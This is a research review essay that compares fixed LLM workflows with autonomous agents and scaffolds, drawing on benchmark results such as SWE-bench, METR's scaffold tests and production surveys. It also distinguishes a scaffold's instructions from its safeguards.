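Suppose a workflow handles 98% of ordinary requests and none of the unforeseen ones, while an agent handles 90% and 60%. The workflow then does better overall if fewer than about 12% of requests are unforeseen. If a new model raises the agent to 97% on ordinary requests, that limit falls to 1.6%. This comparison treats all failures as equal, but passing a customer to a person does much less harm than refunding the wrong ticket.

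### Agentless

The best-known argument for fixed steps comes from software repair. In 2024 most research tools for fixing bugs in real projects were agents that chose when to search, edit and run code. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a system that took those choices away from the model:

1. The model reads a list of the project's files and picks suspicious ones, and a search by similarity of meaning adds more.
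2. The model narrows these files down to particular classes and functions, then to places to edit. It does the last part four times.
3. For each of the four sets of places, the model writes ten patches.
4. The model writes tests that try to reproduce the bug. Code runs these and the project's existing tests, filters the patches by the results, and submits the most common patch among those left.

With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent, which let the model choose its actions, fixed 18% to 23% at $1.62 to $2.53, depending on the model. No open-source system did better at the time, but several commercial ones did, and the best fixed 43%. Agentless also only narrowly beat AutoCodeRover-v2, an open-source system that let GPT-4o decide what code to look up and fixed 30.7%.

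The approach remained in use after it lost the top place in the rankings. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version to train and test models in late 2025, partly because a short, fixed search for the right files leaves the model more room to reason about the repair.

### The same model with and without fixed steps

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, built a workflow by hand for each of 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine, planning and tax, and compared it with a ReAct agent given the same tools. Both used DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows averaged 64% correct at $0.70 per 100 examples, while the agents averaged 56% at $1.66.

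The workflows scored higher on 12 tasks and the agents on seven. The workflows' widest leads were on questions about financial reports (75% to 32%) and tax rules (50% to 15%). The agent scored higher on τ-bench's retail customer service task (56% to 52%), where the customer's replies affect what should happen next.

These results reflect the value of human knowledge as much as that of fixed steps. The team spent about six weeks refining the workflows on practice data, while the agents ran with a default prompt. A single model call with a carefully written prompt and no tools averaged 56%, the same as the agents. Much of that prompt's gain over a basic one came from suggesting a procedure to follow.

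Sometimes the best workflow doesn't need a language model. When Kumar and colleagues had stronger models write workflows, some of the results were ordinary programs that made no model calls. On a meeting-scheduling task, one such program scored 100%, compared with 37% for the handmade workflow.

Fixed workflows do badly when the next step depends on what the last one revealed. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested whether AI could repair the code behind published studies so that it ran again and gave the same results. Qwen3-Coder did consistently better as an agent, in two different scaffolds, than in a fixed sequence of prompts. The paper attributes much of the gap to agents' control over the files and programs they work with.

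### How much freedom companies give agents

Anthropic's guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need consistency, and agents for open-ended problems that take an unpredictable number of steps. It warns that an agent's autonomy raises costs and lets errors compound.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and found that 16 used structured workflows. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and it did so in an isolated environment. In their survey of the builders of 86 agents already in use or on trial, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

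This is good evidence of what companies were willing to trust in 2025, but weaker evidence of what works best. Pan and colleagues did not test the same products with more freedom, and they found many of their contacts through their own professional networks. Teams also had reasons other than accuracy for limiting agents, such as keeping a human expert involved. Structure also had a drawback, because scaffolds and prompts came to depend on the quirks of a particular model. One team had to keep old models running because new ones broke its agents.

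### The case for less structure

Researchers in coding have gone furthest in removing structure. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent is a loop of about 100 lines of Python in which the model's only tool is a terminal. Its documentation, *mini-swe-agent*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro fixed 74% of the 500 human-checked bugs in SWE-bench Verified. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) reports 65% for GPT-5, at $0.28 per bug. SWE-bench now uses this loop to compare models because it adds little of its own.

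The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores that suggest scaffolds matter less for better models. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o fixed 23.2% of bugs with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, a gap of 15.6 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored 73.2% with SWE-agent, 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold. The SWE-agent score is for Opus 4 and the mini-SWE-agent score is for Opus 4.5, so part of this smaller gap may come from the model. None of these three scaffolds follows a fixed workflow, so the scores don't show how Agentless, which does, would perform with Opus.

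METR (2026) tested whether the scaffolds that companies sell enable agents to complete longer tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, then repeatedly resampled the results to compare them. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, but the difference was not significant. This result doesn't favour simplicity, since Triframe is more complicated than Codex and uses separate model calls to advise, propose actions and rate them before each step. The companies designed their products for work alongside a person, but nobody was there to answer during METR's tests.

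In one of the Claude Code runs, a plan hindered Opus 4.5. The model wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of trying another approach.

*OOPMAS* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that stronger models benefit from flexibility. It compares AFlow, which finds one workflow in advance and applies it to every question, with a system in which the model writes a new team of agents for each question. With the small model GPT-5-nano, the fixed workflow scored 65.4% and the flexible system 51.0%, because the code the model wrote was too unreliable. With GPT-5.2, the flexible system reached 92.4%, while the fixed workflow stayed at about 65%. That is an unusually bad result for a workflow, since better models normally do each step better too, and it may reflect how AFlow searches for workflows.

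Weak models, by contrast, gain a lot from structure. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and its score rose by an average of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper reports that stronger models have less to gain and that a scaffold can make them fail on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tests whether a model can be trained to work without its scaffold. Trained models of the same size never fully matched the original with its scaffold, but larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a model limited to short reasoning can't reproduce every search that a scaffold can carry out.

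### How much scaffolds matter for one model

If good models need little help, changing the scaffold should hardly affect their scores, and some comparisons fit this prediction. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between coding scaffolds that used the same model, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment-banking tasks in three scaffolds and also found modest differences in quality.

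Other papers found very large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collected results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested retail customer service, and *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules.

| Task | Model | Worse scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
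| Software repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (general-purpose) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| Software repair | GPT-5 | 12% (general-purpose) | 46% (SWE-agent) |
| Retail service | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% (ReAct) | 73% (direct tool calls) |
| Retail service | GPT-4o | 40% (ReAct) | 67% (direct tool calls) |
| Banking rules | Qwen3.8-flash-next | 82.1% (must search for the policy) | 93.6% (second model reviews) |

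The retail figures come from only 15 tasks, and repeating a single test could move a score by 13 points. But the gaps in software repair are too large to dismiss, and both models were recent when researchers tested them. *Mingbird* (2026) also cites a comparison by Starace in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score on GAIA by up to 28 points.

Almost none of these comparisons tests fixed steps against free choice, though. The model chooses its own steps in both software-repair scaffolds and in both retail ones, and the scaffolds differ in how the model views files, calls tools and receives results. When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, it spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept getting file paths wrong after it changed folders, until the tool required full paths. So a large scaffold effect can come from a good interface rather than a prescribed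 method.

Costs vary much more than scores. Vats and Golev found up to 40-fold differences in the tokens used per solved task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found, in public results for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks, that changing the scaffold could make the same accuracy up to 100 times cheaper to reach. On GAIA, the same scaffold change improved some models and hurt others. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex and likewise found no consistent winner. A company that changes its model may therefore have to choose its scaffold again.

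### Instructions and safeguards

Arguments about structure often conflate instructions with safeguards. A scaffold may include instructions for solving the task, such as finding the file before writing the patch. It may also include safeguards such as tests, saved state and recovery after a failure, which work whatever method the model uses.

Agentless had both, and its safeguards account for much of its success. With fixed steps and a majority vote among the patches, it fixed 77 bugs, close to the 74 fixed by Moatless, an agent that chooses its own steps, using the same model. Filtering patches with the project's existing tests raised the total to 81, and adding tests written by the model raised it to 96. For 126 bugs, at least one of the 40 patches was right, so better checks could have raised the total further without changing the steps.

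Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, separated instructions from enforcement more cleanly. Their agent carries out a purchasing project while the user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions finished ones again. The agent must do each permitted step exactly once. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B completed a whole project without an error when it did not reason before each turn.

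| What the scaffold does with the record of finished and blocked steps | Success |
|---|---|
| Leaves the model to work it out from the conversation | 38% |
| Shows an accurate checklist | 55% |
| Tells the model each turn what the record implies, such as "already done" | 84% |
| Does the same and also refuses any action that contradicts the record | 98% |

Success with the first three methods rose as the model became more capable, while success with enforcement stayed at about the same high level, so enforcement's advantage shrank. Once the model reasoned before each turn, refusing wrong actions was no longer significantly better than telling the model what to do.

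The benefit also depends on which errors a model makes. On a set of airline tasks, enforcement raised the 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a 35-billion-parameter model, which rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, the scaffold had to determine from a vague cue whether it was time to act, and enforcing the result made the smaller model perform worse than it did with no help.

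Instructions can still help strong models, but outdated ones can harm them. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), good step-by-step guidance improved results in 8 of 12 pairings of a frontier model with a task, by up to 16.8 points. When the guidance became misleading partway through, models did worse in 10 of the 12 pairings than when the guidance simply stopped, because they kept relying on it.

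In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a scaffold that built whole applications from a short request, and how parts of it were removed as the models improved. A planner wrote a specification, a generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running program to look for faults. With Opus 4.5, the full scaffold cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but its video-game maker produced playable games, while games made with the single agent's version didn't respond to the controls.

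With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints, and the model still worked coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept the planner because the model built less ambitious programs without it. The planner described the product and left the detailed method to the generator. The engineer also kept the evaluator in a reduced role, where it found that a music program's record button didn't record anything. For tasks well within the new model's ability, though, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense.

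We would expect this if instructions about method lose value before checks do, but the evidence is one engineer's impressions of a few runs. No study seems to have removed instructions and safeguards separately, on the same tasks, over several generations of models.

Some safeguards have also become obsolete quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic's scaffold periodically started a fresh agent with a written handover. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the resets became "dead weight". Although the resets were a form of saved state and recovery, they lasted only one generation because they compensated for a weakness in the model.

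How a system recovers from failures also affects its results. *CAX-Agent* (2026) compared ways of handling failures in scripts for engineering simulations. Letting the model work out a repair scored 0.42 points higher on a four-point completion scale than applying fixed repair rules, which were not significantly better than no recovery at all. The scaffold was more useful here for detecting failures and allowing another attempt than for prescribing the repair.

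Safeguards against problems outside the model should last longer than safeguards against the model's own mistakes, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but can't prevent a server from failing halfway through a refund. Anthropic's newer system keeps a permanent log of each session, separate from both the scaffold and the machine where the agent's code runs. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last recorded event.
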